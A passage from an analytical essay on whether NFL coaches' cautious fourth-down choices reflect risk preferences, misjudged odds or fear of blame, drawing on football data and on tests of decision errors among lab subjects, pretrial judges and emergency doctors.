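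With three regions, the preferences are no longer identifiable, meaning that the data can't determine them uniquely. Because there are only three actions, an analyst can divide the states into regions by whether coaches usually punt, kick a field goal or go for it, then give each region a τ that makes its usual action optimal. The model then matches the most common choice in every state, so its risk preferences only restate what coaches usually do. No model of this kind can fit better, even one that gives each of the 99 states its own τ.

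An error rate of 15 percent may not be small, either. Ruscio and Guiliano found that coaches went for it on only 13 percent of fourth downs from the 2001 to 2019 seasons. A forecaster who always predicted a kick, and always guessed the right kind, would have had a similar error rate. The comparison is a little harsh, because attempts were more common by 2022 and the forecaster could guess the wrong kind of kick. But most fourth downs are obvious kicks, and almost any cautious objective will match those.

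### Two risk tolerances for one known objective

The comparison with Baldwin's model also happened to test the method. A coach's objective can't be observed directly, but the model's recommendations are known to be chosen to maximize win probability everywhere on the field. Sandholtz and colleagues therefore expected the same τ in both halves.

The researchers estimated a higher tolerance for risk in the opponent's half for the model, as they had for the coaches. The difference was smaller in some win-probability bands, but the pattern was the same, which surprised them. The model's tolerance for risk does not actually rise past midfield, although the estimates alone would suggest that it does.

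Sandholtz and colleagues suggest two possible causes. One is selection bias, because better teams face more of their fourth downs in the opponent's half and teams with good prospects are more likely to try. The other is the complexity of Baldwin's model, which combines many decision trees.

The choice of a quantile as the objective could produce the same pattern even with perfect data. Suppose the kick has a nearly certain result and the attempt either works or fails. A coach with a given τ goes for it whenever the chance of failure is below τ, however much is at stake. A coach who maximizes win probability does consider the stakes, and goes for it whenever the chance of success is above the break-even rate, which we can call b. His chance of failure is then below 1 − b. The two coaches behave identically when

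τ = 1 − b.

The break-even rate depends on the situation, so a coach with a single, unchanging objective will seem to have a different τ in each. Romer's estimates give these values:

| Situation | Break-even chance of success | τ that a win-maximizer would seem to have |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth and 4, own 25 | 47% | 0.53 |
| Fourth and 1, opponent's 35 to 40 | 39% | 0.61 |
| Fourth and goal on the 2 | 18% | 0.82 |

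Real punts are not certain, so these figures are approximate. But they rise in the same direction as the estimates for Baldwin's model.

So the method probably also accounts for part of coaches' apparently greater boldness in the opponent's half, though it isn't clear how much. Comparing coaches with Baldwin's model in the same half and at the same win probability is safer, because the distortion affects both. It still shows coaches to be more cautious than the model almost everywhere. Sandholtz and colleagues point out that even this gap may be somewhat too large, because Baldwin's model relies on the same records other analysts use, which have selection bias and rounded distances.

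### A mistaken coach gets the same estimate

In their conclusion, Sandholtz and colleagues write that their approach can both predict what coaches will do and reveal why. The claim about prediction is reasonable as long as coaches keep behaving as they have. The claim about reasons depends on the assumption that the choices were optimal, which is in dispute.

Consider the fourth and 4 at the 38-yard line again, this time with a coach who wants only to maximize expected points but is too pessimistic. He believes that a field goal would succeed 35 percent of the time instead of 60, and that an attempt would succeed 25 percent of the time instead of 50. As he sees it, the field goal is worth

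0.35 × 2.4 − 0.65 × 1.7 = −0.27 points,

and going for it is worth

0.25 × 2.9 − 0.75 × 1.3 = −0.25 points.

He punts because a punt is worth about 0. The method estimates that his τ is below 0.40, as it would for a coach who knew the true odds and preferred to be safe. If he is equally pessimistic every week, more data will make the estimate look more reliable, and the model might fit his choices perfectly even though they are mistakes.

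Researchers can check an estimated objective by asking the experts about it. Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, did this at the Dow Chemical Company, where planners decide how much of each product a plant should make before it switches to the next. The researchers used 70 past plans to estimate how much weight the planners gave to each of seven possible aims, such as avoiding shortages and keeping the plant running. They then drew eleven conclusions from their models and put them to an expert planner, who confirmed nine and rejected two.

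Both of the rejected conclusions came from a model that predicted the plans fairly well. The first was that planners cared more about stock levels at the end of a production run than at the start. The planner said that if anything the opposite was true, and the estimates reversed when Dixit and colleagues let the weights change over the planning period. The second was that planners were willing to trade idle time against other aims. The planner said they almost never considered it. The past plans contained a few short, unexplained gaps in production, and the model could match them only by giving no more than moderate weight to keeping the plant running. Dixit and colleagues suspect that outside events caused the gaps, in which case the moderate weight reflected those events rather than a preference.

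Interviews would be less conclusive with coaches, who have reason to present a mistake as good judgement and may not want to admit that they fear for their jobs. Interviews also couldn't show whether coaches have the odds right. Testing that would require asking coaches before the play how likely an attempt was to succeed, then comparing their answers with what happened.

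## How coaches changed as evidence and rules changed

Coaches may kick all season because they prefer safety or because they misjudge the odds, and Romer thought that their behaviour over time would show which. In 2005 he predicted that coaches who disliked swings in their chance of winning would keep kicking, while those who had the odds wrong would gradually correct their mistake through experience, better data and published analysis.

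Coaches became much bolder, as we would expect if their earlier caution had been a mistake. But the rules, the quality of play and the critics changed over the same years, and any of these changes could have made coaches bolder even if they had not been making a mistake.

### A flat decade, then a fast one

NFL teams went for it on fourth down 463 times in 1994, 456 times in 2004 and 451 times in 2014, according to Fox Sports' *Why NFL Offenses Are Going For It on Fourth Down* (2025). Romer's first draft had been public for twelve years by 2014, with no visible effect on these totals.

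The rise began around 2017, when bold fourth-down choices helped the Philadelphia Eagles win the Super Bowl. Teams succeeded on 223 fourth downs that season. With a week left in the 2025 season, they had succeeded on 462 of a record 837 attempts, according to Fox Sports' *NFL's fourth-down revolution and new rules lead to record-low punts in 2025*. The table combines figures from the two articles, and the per-game attempts and the last row are calculated from their totals.

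| | 2014 | 2024 | 2025, with a week left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 451 | 766 | 837 |
| Attempts per game | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Success rate | 46% | 57% | 55% |
| Punts per game | 9.3 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| Attempts per 100 punts | 19 | 37 | 46 |

Coaches now also go for it on fourth down more often in the playoffs. A decade ago, a whole postseason of 11 games had 19 fourth-down attempts. In January 2026, the first weekend of the playoffs had 29, and 15 succeeded, according to Newsday (2026). Ben Johnson, in his first year coaching the Chicago Bears, went for it about six times in one of those games. Two of the failed attempts led to Green Bay touchdowns and helped put the Bears behind 21–3, but they came back to win.

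### Separating choices from opportunities

These totals overstate how much coaches changed their minds. Between 2014 and 2024, punts fell by 1.8 per game and fourth-down attempts rose by about 1.1. Even if every extra attempt replaced a punt, more than a third of the drop in punts must have come from something else, such as longer field goals or fewer stalled drives.

Totals are even less useful for comparing coaches, because a losing team has to go for it whatever its coach is like. Dan Campbell set a league record with 44 attempts in his first season in Detroit, when his team won three games. His team made 33 attempts in 2024, and CBS News notes that the only two teams with more won three games each. The league's table, *2025 NFL offense downs stats by Team*, lists the New York Jets with 41 attempts, the Tennessee Titans with 35 and Johnson's Bears with 29.

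Yet Johnson ranked as the league's third-boldest coach that year in an index by Aaron Schatz of the analytics company FTN. The index counts only certain fourth downs, and A to Z Sports' *The Lions are likely about to be more aggressive than ever* reports its results. Campbell scored 2.02, the highest of any coach who lasted the full season, and went for it on all nine of his qualifying fourth-and-1s. Mike Kafka scored 2.47 in seven games as interim coach of the New York Giants. An interim coach has very little job security to protect, so Kafka's boldness fits the career explanation, but seven games is a small sample.

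Half a season isn't enough to establish which coaches are most aggressive either. At the end of October, *Ben Johnson is going for it on fourth down* (Smith, 2026) ranked Johnson ahead of Campbell. Two weeks later, *Lions vs. Patriots matches up this year's two most aggressive head coaches* (Smith, 2026) gave the top two places to Campbell and New England's Mike Vrabel.

It is better to hold the situation fixed and ask how often teams went for it. On fourth and 1 in the opponent's half, that rate rose from 70 percent in 2014 to 88 percent in 2024, and punts fell from 14 to 3. Across the whole field, the rate on fourth and 1 rose from 42 to 71 percent, so it must have risen much more in teams' own half. If half of all fourth-and-1s happen on each side of midfield, the rate in a team's own half went from

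(42 − 0.5 × 70) / 0.5 = 14 percent in 2014 to

(71 − 0.5 × 88) / 0.5 = 54 percent in 2024.

The even split is a guess, but moving it by five points either way still leaves a rise of about 40 points. Romer had found coaches most reluctant to go for it in this part of the field, where a failed attempt looks worst. Teams have also started to go for it there before they are desperate. They ran 67 fourth-down plays from inside their own 40-yard line before the fourth quarter in 2024, up from nine in 1994. Very little of that increase can come from a change in how often they had the chance.

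### What else changed

A new kickoff rule in 2024, adjusted in 2025, moved the average starting position after a kickoff forward by more than five yards in two years. More possessions now start close to scoring range, so coaches face more fourth downs in parts of the field where going for it is attractive.

The rule also changes the calculated optimum. By Romer's estimates 18 yards of field position are worth about a point, so five yards are worth about 0.28. On fourth and goal from the 2-yard line, a team that goes for it avoids this extra cost of kicking off the 55 percent of the time that it fails to score. The rule therefore adds

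0.55 × 0.28 = 0.15 points

to the advantage of going for it, which Romer had put at 1.3. A coach who responded to this would be right to do so and might have been right before, too. But the effect is small, and it came too late to explain most of the change. Sandholtz and colleagues' estimates of coaches' tolerance for risk were already rising between 2014 and 2022.

Better kicking should have made coaches go for it less often on fourth down. Teams can now prepare kicking balls in advance, which adds a few yards to a kicker's range. By late December 2025, they had tried 105 field goals from at least 55 yards that season, a record. A 55-yard kick comes from a play that starts around the opponent's 37-yard line, where Romer advised going for it even with many yards to gain. Trying a field goal from there might have been a mistake in 2000 but the right choice in 2025. The rise in fourth-down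 attempts is more impressive because one of the alternatives was improving at the same time.

A team can go for it more often on fourth down even if its coach's attitude to risk hasn't changed. Musket Fire's *Patriots' 4th-down surge might say more about Andy Borregales* (2026) suggests that Patriots coach Mike Vrabel may be going for it because he doesn't trust his young kicker.

Teams also got better at short-yardage plays, with their success rate on fourth and 1 rising from 65 percent in 2014 to 71 percent in 2024. Some of that may come from how they now play the earlier downs. A to Z Sports describes the Arizona Cardinals as running the ball a lot to reach a manageable fourth down. A coach who has already decided to use all four downs can call a safe run on third and 6, gain four or five yards and go for it on fourth. Romer had expected something like this, since being stopped just short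 on third down matters less to a team that plans to try again.

A coach who decides to go for it more often on fourth down can then make several new attempts, because the coach also creates the opportunities. This also makes comparisons at a fixed distance slightly less reliable. If teams now plan for short fourth downs, the actual distances rounded to fourth-and-1 may have been shorter in 2024 than in 2014.

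### How a fixed taste can produce new choices

Romer's forecast assumed that a coach who dislikes risk would keep kicking. That follows only if the odds stay the same.

Take a coach who counts each percentage point of lost win probability three times as heavily as a point gained. On Romer's fourth and 1, with 6 points to gain and 4 to lose, this coach goes for it when the chance of success, p, satisfies

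p × 6 > 3 × (1 − p) × 4,

which means when p is above 67 percent. Teams succeeded on 64 percent of their fourth-and-1 attempts in the opponent's half in 2014 and on 72 percent in 2024. This coach would have punted in 2014 and gone for it in 2024 without learning anything or changing his taste.

I doubt that this explains most of the rise. By the same arithmetic, only coaches with a weight between about 2.7 and 3.9 would have switched, since those below that range would have gone for it all along and those above it would still be punting. A large share of the league would have to fall in that range by coincidence to account for the whole change, and the change in teams' own half is even larger.

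Turnover is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Most of the league's teams have changed coach since 2023, so the coaches of 2014 and those of 2024 are largely different people. If owners have started hiring bolder coaches, the league's behaviour could change without any individual coach changing. Mike Tomlin, who had coached the Pittsburgh Steelers since 2007, was still making "hyper-conservative" decisions in 2024, according to NBC Sports' *NFL head coach fourth down decisions*. Testing whether individual coaches changed would require following the same coaches across many seasons, because league totals don't separate them from new hires.

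### How published analysis changes the blame

Even if individual coaches did change, they may have been responding to their critics rather than to the odds. In his forecast, Romer treats published analysis as something coaches learn from, but fans, reporters and owners also read it.

Some reporters now blame coaches for kicking. The Steelers won their first game of the 2024 season 18–10 with six field goals, but NBC Sports still criticised Tomlin because, by its figures, four of those kicks had lowered his team's chance of winning, by as much as 6 percentage points. It also ranked two of his fourth-quarter punts among the worst decisions in recent league history. By its estimate, one of them cut the Steelers' chance of winning from 66 percent to 52. Few fourth-down decisions matter that much, so the 14-point drop may include some of what happened after the kick. Twenty years earlier, few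 reporters would have complained about punts in a win.

In 2021, the NFL's own website also graded coaches' decisions. *NFL Week 9's biggest decisions* scores each choice by how much it raised or lowered the team's chance of winning, as estimated before the play.

Coaches whose attempts fail now have defenders, too. After several of the Jets' attempts failed in October, *Jets made the 'right' call to go for it* (The Jet Press, 2026) argued that the decisions were correct. In November, *Minnesota Vikings' key decision sparked controversy, but it was the right call* (Forness, 2026) made the same case for Kevin O'Connell.

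Coaches still get the older kind of blame, for going for it on fourth down and failing. In 2021, Brandon Staley's Los Angeles Chargers went for it five times in a game against Kansas City, with little success. Awful Announcing's *NFL broadcasts really need to add an analytics guru* sums up the television commentary as "Take the points!" and asks why nobody blamed the defense, which had let Kansas City go 95 yards after one of the failures. Commentators also still judge these decisions partly by their results. Maaddi (2024), in *The reward isn't always greater than the risk for aggressive coaches*, wrote that the Eagles' coach, Nick Sirianni, "got away with" two failed attempts because his team held on to win, while two other coaches that weekend were not as lucky.

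Criticism of punts can change what a self-interested coach does even if it is weaker than criticism of failed attempts. On Romer's fourth and 1, punts need to draw only about 40 percent as much criticism as failed attempts. Reporters and fans may well have reached that level in some cities but not in others.

Published recommendations also give a coach something to point to if the attempt fails. University of Texas coach Steve Sarkisian went for it on fourth and 2 on the opening possession of a game against Ohio State. He told CBS Sports that he had already planned to go for it and that "the book", the printed advice that coaches carry, "reaffirmed" the decision. His account may be accurate, but a coach who had been afraid to go for it would also have good reason to cite the book, because doing so spreads the blame.

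The same pressure could push coaches past the optimum. Jason Garrett, a former Dallas Cowboys coach, warned in his interview with Pro Football Network against "painting myself into a corner just because I'm known as a gambler". Schatz writes that Campbell sometimes goes for it even when a kick is the better choice according to the models. Campbell may know something about his team that the models leave out, and PFF finds that Detroit's aggressiveness has worked. If he is wrong, though, he is being too aggressive, which nobody worried about in 2005 and which should be rare in a league that was only correcting an old mistake.

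The timing of the change also fits the blame explanation slightly better than the knowledge explanation. Romer's figures had been public since 2002. The Eagles' championship in the 2017 season added almost nothing to what people knew about the chance of gaining a yard, but it showed that a bold coach could end up admired, and other coaches quickly followed.

Coaches may also find a championship team's example more persuasive than a calculation. That would be a reasoning error, and it might explain both why they ignored Romer's analysis for so long and why they changed when they did. The rise in fourth-down attempts is evidence against a fixed preference for safety as the main cause of their caution, but Romer's forecast doesn't show whether coaches learned the odds or learned what critics would accept.

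### Overreacting within a single game

A coach's taste for risk and his job security shouldn't change much between the first quarter and the third. If his choices depend on how the last attempt turned out, a misreading of the evidence is the more likely reason.

Roach and Owens found this kind of overreaction, mainly to failures, in the league's play-by-play data. They attribute it partly to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

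In 2021, Mike McCarthy's Dallas Cowboys failed on two short fourth downs in one quarter. McCarthy punted on the next, though the chance of success was about 75 percent. According to the estimate on the league's website, punting lowered the team's chance of winning by 5.1 percentage points compared with going for it. That was more than the combined 4.1 points his two earlier attempts had been worth when he decided to make them.

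Two failures are some evidence that a play won't work today. The question is how much. Suppose a coach starts with a 64 percent success rate, Romer's figure for fourth and 1, and treats it as the record of n earlier attempts. After two more failures his estimate should be

0.64 × n / (n + 2).

If a coach gives the league's record the weight of 100 attempts, two failures lower his estimate from 64 percent to 62.7, which shouldn't change any decision that wasn't already close. They would push it below 40 percent, the point at which Romer's fourth and 1 becomes a punt, only if he treated everything he knew before the game as worth about three attempts. A coach who has just watched the opposing line overpower his own can reasonably give those failures more weight than ordinary ones, but he would have to give them far more to justify punting.

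Coaches sometimes carry their reaction to failed attempts into later seasons. Football Perspective's *Coaches Corner* follows Mike Smith of the Atlanta Falcons through 17 attempts in similar situations. He succeeded on 13 of the first 14, then failed three times in a row, twice in the same playoff game, and had not tried again by the time of the article. His overall success rate was still 76 percent. Fear of blame could explain this as well as misjudgement could, because people remember failures in playoff games.

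Long records of success seem to affect coaches much less than the results of two plays, though the long record should teach them more. PFF looked at fourth-down results from 2021 to 2025 and found that some of the most successful teams still went for it no more often than average. This comparison isn't entirely fair to their coaches, because successful teams are ahead more often and have less need to gamble.

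*Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2011) found a similar pattern between games. Professional football coaches were more likely to change strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was narrow. A team learns almost the same thing about its strategy from a one-point loss as from a one-point win, so the coach should react to both in nearly the same way. Lefgren and colleagues call this outcome bias, judging a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew beforehand. Owners and reporters are prone to it too, and a coach may change strategy after a narrow loss to satisfy them.

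## Laboratory, courtroom and hospital tests that separate preferences from errors

Football records don't show what a coach believed before the play, or whether he would have chosen differently after seeing the odds. Researchers in other fields have come closer to answering such questions about the people they study. Some let people in a laboratory reconsider their choices. Others study judges and doctors, who repeatedly make the same kind of decision about people assigned to them more or less at random.

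### Avoiding immediate defeat

Suppose a team scores a touchdown as time runs out and now trails by one point. It can kick the extra point to tie the game and force overtime, or run one play from the 2-yard line for two points, which wins or loses the game immediately. In *Sudden-death Aversion*, Walker, Risen and colleagues (2018) counted how often NFL teams kicked to force overtime, using ten years of data, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Sudden-Death Aversion*. They also studied shots in professional basketball. They call it sudden-death aversion when people avoid a "fast" strategy that is more likely to succeed but risks immediate defeat, and choose a "slow" one that has worse odds but keeps the contest going.

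The extra point is weak evidence of a mistake by itself. If the kick succeeds 95 percent of the time and overtime is an even contest, kicking wins

0.95 × 0.5 = 47.5 percent

of games, and Romer put the chance of scoring from the 2-yard line at 45 percent. For evenly matched teams, the two choices are about equally good. A weaker team has more reason to go for two. If its chance in overtime is only 40 percent, kicking wins 38 percent of the time, and underdogs do only slightly worse than other teams on a single play.

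The experiments are more useful because they bear on why people avoid the fast strategy. Walker and colleagues found the same aversion in a military scenario, where football custom can't have been the cause. Their subjects focused on the risk of losing immediately with the fast strategy and neglected the risk of losing later with the slow one. That is faulty reasoning for someone who only wants to win, because losing in overtime is as bad as losing earlier.

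In another experiment, people were more pessimistic about the same risky strategy when they could have avoided it than when they had to use it. Someone who merely disliked sudden defeat might feel worse about an optional gamble but would have no reason to think it less likely to work, so part of the aversion seems to be a false belief. *For the win (or tie)* (Medical Xpress, 2018) quotes the researchers as writing that the aversion can make people "feel that a strategy with better odds is riskier".

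Walker and colleagues connect both tendencies to the blame people expect from themselves and others, so a subject who picks the slow strategy may be misjudging the odds, protecting a reputation, or both. One way to find out is to show people what they chose and let them change it.

### Letting people correct their own choices

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, separated preferences from errors among 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They count a choice as a mistake if it breaks a rule that the person would follow after fully understanding it.

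Subjects first read a series of rules for choosing between lotteries, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C". Coloured circles stood for the lotteries, and subjects didn't know what each one paid. For each rule, they decided whether to have their choices follow it automatically or to choose for themselves. Any of these decisions could determine their pay, so they had a reason to adopt only the rules they agreed with. On average, about 85 percent adopted each of the six standard rules.

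Next, subjects made 33 choices between actual lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck picked these from earlier studies in which people had broken the rules. Adopting a rule did not make subjects more likely to follow it. They broke the rules they had adopted 30 percent of the time, and those they had declined 24 percent of the time.

Finally, the screen showed each subject the rule they had adopted next to the choices that broke it. Subjects could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. The table gives the percentage of conflicts that ended in each way. In the few remaining cases, subjects did both or made new choices that still broke the rule.

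| Rule | What it requires | Conflicts | Changed the choice to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Choose the same way each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | If A is your choice from A, B and C, choose A over B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
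| Branch independence | Ignore a part that both lotteries share | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | Keep your choice when both lotteries are mixed equally with a third | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | Choose the lottery with better chances at every prize level | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the 47 percent as mistaken choices and the 13 percent as mistaken endorsements of a rule. The conflicts that subjects left alone are harder to interpret, because some subjects may have been tired. Subjects left 31 percent of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise and 40 percent at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second version, where declining a rule cost $1 and so subjects faced more conflicts, the share left alone rose from 33 to 65 percent.

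Stochastic dominance is the rule that matters most for fourth down. A football game has only two outcomes that count, so a coach who cares only about winning breaks the rule whenever he takes the option with the lower chance of winning. Ninety percent of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects adopted the rule, more than adopted any other, and 85 percent of those who adopted it broke it at least once. Yet they corrected their choices in fewer than a third of these conflicts. They may not have seen why their choices broke the rule, since lotteries with several prizes are hard to compare. A coach comparing a 53 percent chance of winning with a 51 percent chance would not have that difficulty.

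### How much of the revision is pressure

People may change an answer out of embarrassment when shown that they contradicted themselves. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule, for example "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose C over A". If subjects were just obeying the experimenter, they should have adopted these rules too, but only about 11 percent adopted each one.

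The few subjects who adopted an absurd rule and then broke it give a rough measure of the pressure. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 20 percent of conflicts and dropped the rule in 35 percent. If the same pressure affects the sensible rules, it accounts for 20 of the 47 percentage points for those rules, leaving 27. But people who adopt absurd rules may be unusually compliant or inattentive. Subjects who had adopted both a rule and its opposite changed their choices to fit the sensible rule in 40 percent of conflicts and the absurd one in 19 percent, a difference of 21 points, so pressure or confusion explains much of the revision but not all of it.

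For some rules it may explain everything. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the experiment online with 500 people, using only the independence rule. Subjects changed their choices to fit the rule in 31 percent of conflicts, and to fit its opposite also in 31 percent. Those with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule, while those with above-average scores did each about equally often. This casts doubt on the method's assumption that the revised choice is the more considered one.

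Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data. The original analysis had counted several conflicts from one person as if they came from different people, and had given more weight to rules with more questions. After correcting both problems, they found only two rules, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, for which people revised their choices significantly more often to fit the sensible rule than to fit its opposite. Some of the other four results may be negative only because there were too few data. For example, only 5 percent of subjects had adopted the opposite of consistency, so there was almost nothing to compare.

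Bayle and colleagues then ran the irrelevant-alternatives test online with 451 new people. Those who had adopted the rule and broken it corrected an average of 21 percent of their violations, compared with 7 percent for the opposite rule. The effect is real, but people left most of their violations uncorrected.

A redesigned experiment found that most clear violations were intentional. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd rules had made the sensible ones look better than they were, so they dropped the absurd ones. They also called each rule a "choice assistant", let subjects review all their choices under a rule at once, and included subjects who had never adopted the rule. They classified a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing and following the rule, and as intentional if they ended up rejecting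 the rule and still breaking it.

Researchers tested 237 people in Bonn on four rules, giving 948 combinations of person and rule. About a quarter of these were violations that met the definition of either a mistake or an intentional violation, and 70 percent of those were intentional. For stochastic dominance, however, mistakes and intentional violations were about equally common.

Herweg and colleagues deliberately chose lotteries in which regret gave people a reason to break the rules. In one pair, both lotteries offered a 20 percent chance of €30, but the better one offered a 42 percent chance of €9 and the worse one 38 percent. A single random number decided what both would pay. On a fifth of the draws, the better lottery would pay nothing and the worse one €30. Someone who dreaded finding out that they had missed the €30 could knowingly choose the worse lottery. They adapted the pair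 from a 1992 experiment in which 42 percent of 90 subjects chose the worse lottery.

A coach near the goal line faces a similar asymmetry. If he goes for it and fails, he knows he gave up three nearly certain points, but if he kicks, he never learns whether the attempt would have worked. He might understand the odds perfectly, know what he gives up by kicking, and still prefer to kick.

The share of violations that count as mistakes therefore depends heavily on the rule, the lotteries and how the experimenter presents the conflict. We cannot use the percentages from these studies to estimate how many punts are mistakes. Researchers could still use the method on coaches, since it lets people say whether they stand by a choice.

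### What else a judge might want

Researchers can't ask judges to reconsider thousands of past decisions, but the records of those decisions are unusually informative. In New York City, judges decide whether to release defendants before trial or keep them in jail. According to *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024), the judges base this decision on a prediction of whether the defendant would fail to appear in court.

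In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared judges with an algorithm that predicts what defendants would do if released. In the working-paper version, they also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' own decisions, and concluded that judges treat noise as useful information.

Kleinberg and colleagues faced the same selection problem as football analysts, because nobody can see what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Random assignment partly solves this problem. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, explains that cases in these data go at random to judges who differ in leniency. The defendants a strict judge jailed therefore resemble some of those a lenient judge released, and the researchers can see what the released defendants did. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the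 researchers simulated several possibilities.

Randomly assigning cases to judges does not reveal what each judge is trying to achieve. Suppose a judge releases a defendant who has a 30 percent chance of missing court and jails another whose chance is 20 percent. By the standard of an algorithm that predicts only missed court dates, this is an error. But if the second defendant is accused of a violent assault, the judge may have ranked the two risks of missing court correctly and jailed that defendant to prevent another assault. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term omitted-payoff bias for this problem, in which the judge's decision depends partly on outcomes that the algorithm does not predict.

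A coach's fear of being fired is an omitted payoff in the same sense. The researcher can add violent crime to the algorithm's list of outcomes, just as an analyst can add blame to a fourth-down model, but neither can be sure the list is complete.

### Testing every permitted preference at once

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, avoids guessing what a judge wants by testing whether any preference of a permitted kind, combined with accurate beliefs, could have produced the judge's decisions. If none could, the judge is making what Rambachan calls systematic prediction mistakes.

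The test starts with a restriction on preferences. A judge can make two kinds of error, releasing someone who then misses court and jailing someone who would have turned up. The relative cost of these errors sets a threshold. For instance, a judge who considers a missed court date 1.5 times as bad as a needless detention should release anyone whose risk is below

1 / (1 + 1.5) = 40 percent.

The test allows the threshold to vary with some characteristics of the defendant, since a judge may be prejudiced against one race, lenient towards the young or harsh towards people accused of violence. But the researcher must also name some characteristics, such as a record of missed court dates, that may change the judge's estimate of the risk but can't change how much risk the judge will accept.

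Without this restriction, a judge could have a separate threshold for every kind of defendant, and almost any pattern of decisions would look rational. In a draft of the paper, Rambachan (2022) suggests three ways to justify the choice of restriction: following earlier research, applying legal or social norms about what a judge should consider, or repeating the test under different restrictions to see whether the answer changes.

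Next, the researcher uses random assignment to limit how many jailed defendants could have failed to appear if released. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 percent of defendants who are of the same race, face the same kind of charge and have each missed one court date before. Of those released, 15 percent fail to appear, which is 13.5 percent of the whole group. If the judge had also released the other 10 percent, at worst all of them would have failed to appear, so the failure rate for the whole group would have been at most 23.5 percent.

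A strict judge receives the same mix of people, because the assignment is random. This judge releases 60 percent of them, and 10 percent of those released fail to appear, which is 6 percent of the group. The 40 percent whom the strict judge jails can therefore account for at most 23.5 − 6 = 17.5 percentage points, and their failure rate can be no higher than

17.5 / 40 = 44 percent.

The last step compares the strict judge's decisions across groups that must share a threshold. For any two such groups, A and B, a judge with accurate beliefs must satisfy

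failure rate of those released from A ≤ highest possible failure rate of those jailed from B.

Suppose group A consists of defendants of the same race and charge who have missed several court dates. The strict judge releases some of them, and half of those released fail to appear. Releasing people whose risk averages 50 percent requires a threshold of at least 50 percent. But the judge also jails people from group B whose risk averages at most 44 percent, which requires a threshold of at most 44 percent. No single threshold is consistent with both decisions, so the judge fails the test.

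Anything the judge might have learned from defendants' manner in court that never entered the record doesn't justify the releases from group A, because if it did, fewer of those defendants would have failed to appear. The judge has ranked the defendants wrongly, releasing riskier people while jailing safer ones.

In a draft covering decisions from 2008 to 2013, Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of the New York judges fail the test, and reports that the result holds under a range of restrictions. The errors are concentrated among defendants whose risk is predictably very high or very low. These judges react too little to the difference in risk between the two groups, as if high-risk defendants were safer than they are and low-risk ones riskier.

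In the draft, using an algorithm only for the decisions where these mistakes occur improves outcomes by up to 20 percent on a worst-case measure that combines missed court dates with detention. Replacing the judges entirely could make outcomes up to 25 percent worse, depending on how much weight society gives each harm. Some of the judges' departures from the algorithm therefore appear to be worth keeping.

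A judge who fails the test either makes mistakes or has preferences that depend on something the researcher has ruled out. For example, the judge might jail people with a record of missed court dates to punish them, or release them out of sympathy. The record would then affect the judge's threshold, and the restriction would be false.

Passing the test proves even less, because the test detects only errors in ranking. Suppose a judge has a threshold of 40 percent but believes every defendant is twice as risky as they are. This judge ranks defendants correctly and jails everyone whose true risk is above 20 percent, as an accurate judge with a threshold of 20 percent would. The test misses such errors, which is partly why the estimate that 20 percent of judges make errors is a minimum.

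### Doctors who test too much and too little

Doctors in an emergency department decide which patients to test for a heart attack. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) built an algorithm that predicts each patient's risk and compared its predictions with doctors' decisions. They found that doctors tested patients whose risk was predictably low and who got no benefit from the test, and did not test some patients whose risk was predictably high.

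A preference for caution can explain why a doctor tests low-risk patients, but not why the same doctor leaves high-risk patients untested. A cautious doctor might test everyone whose risk is above 1 percent, and a less cautious one everyone above 5 percent. Others may disagree with either threshold, but neither doctor should test a patient with a 1 percent risk while sending home another with a 10 percent risk. Raising the threshold to avoid needless tests would leave more high-risk patients untested, and lowering it to catch those patients would add needless tests.

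Fear of blame has the same difficulty. Obermeyer and Mullainathan's slides for a talk, *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, list missed heart attacks as still the top malpractice claim and give an estimate that up to 90 percent of tests are wasted. A doctor who fears being sued has a good reason to order wasteful tests, but an even better reason to test the patients most likely to be having a heart attack.

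The doctors might have had information that the algorithm lacked, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked what later happened to the patients. If doctors skip the test because they can see that a patient is well, the patient should turn out to be well. They also compared patients who arrived on different shifts, because doctors test more on some shifts than on others. According to Rambachan, they attribute some of this variation to staffing, which has nothing to do with how sick a patient is. The comparison is therefore close to a random experiment in testing more, and it confirmed the pattern.

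Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to symptoms that stand out or seem typical of a heart attack, such as chest pain. This would lead the same doctor to test patients who have chest pain but little risk and to leave high-risk patients without chest pain untested.

Like Rambachan's test, this argument depends on limiting what doctors may care about. Researchers in this field usually assume that missing a heart attack is equally bad whoever the patient is. But some high-risk patients are also frail, and a doctor might leave them untested because treatment could harm them. Such a preference, which varies from patient to patient, could produce much the same outcomes as error. It seems less likely to explain the wasted tests, so anyone defending the doctors would need a separate reason for those.

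### Which of these tests could work on coaches

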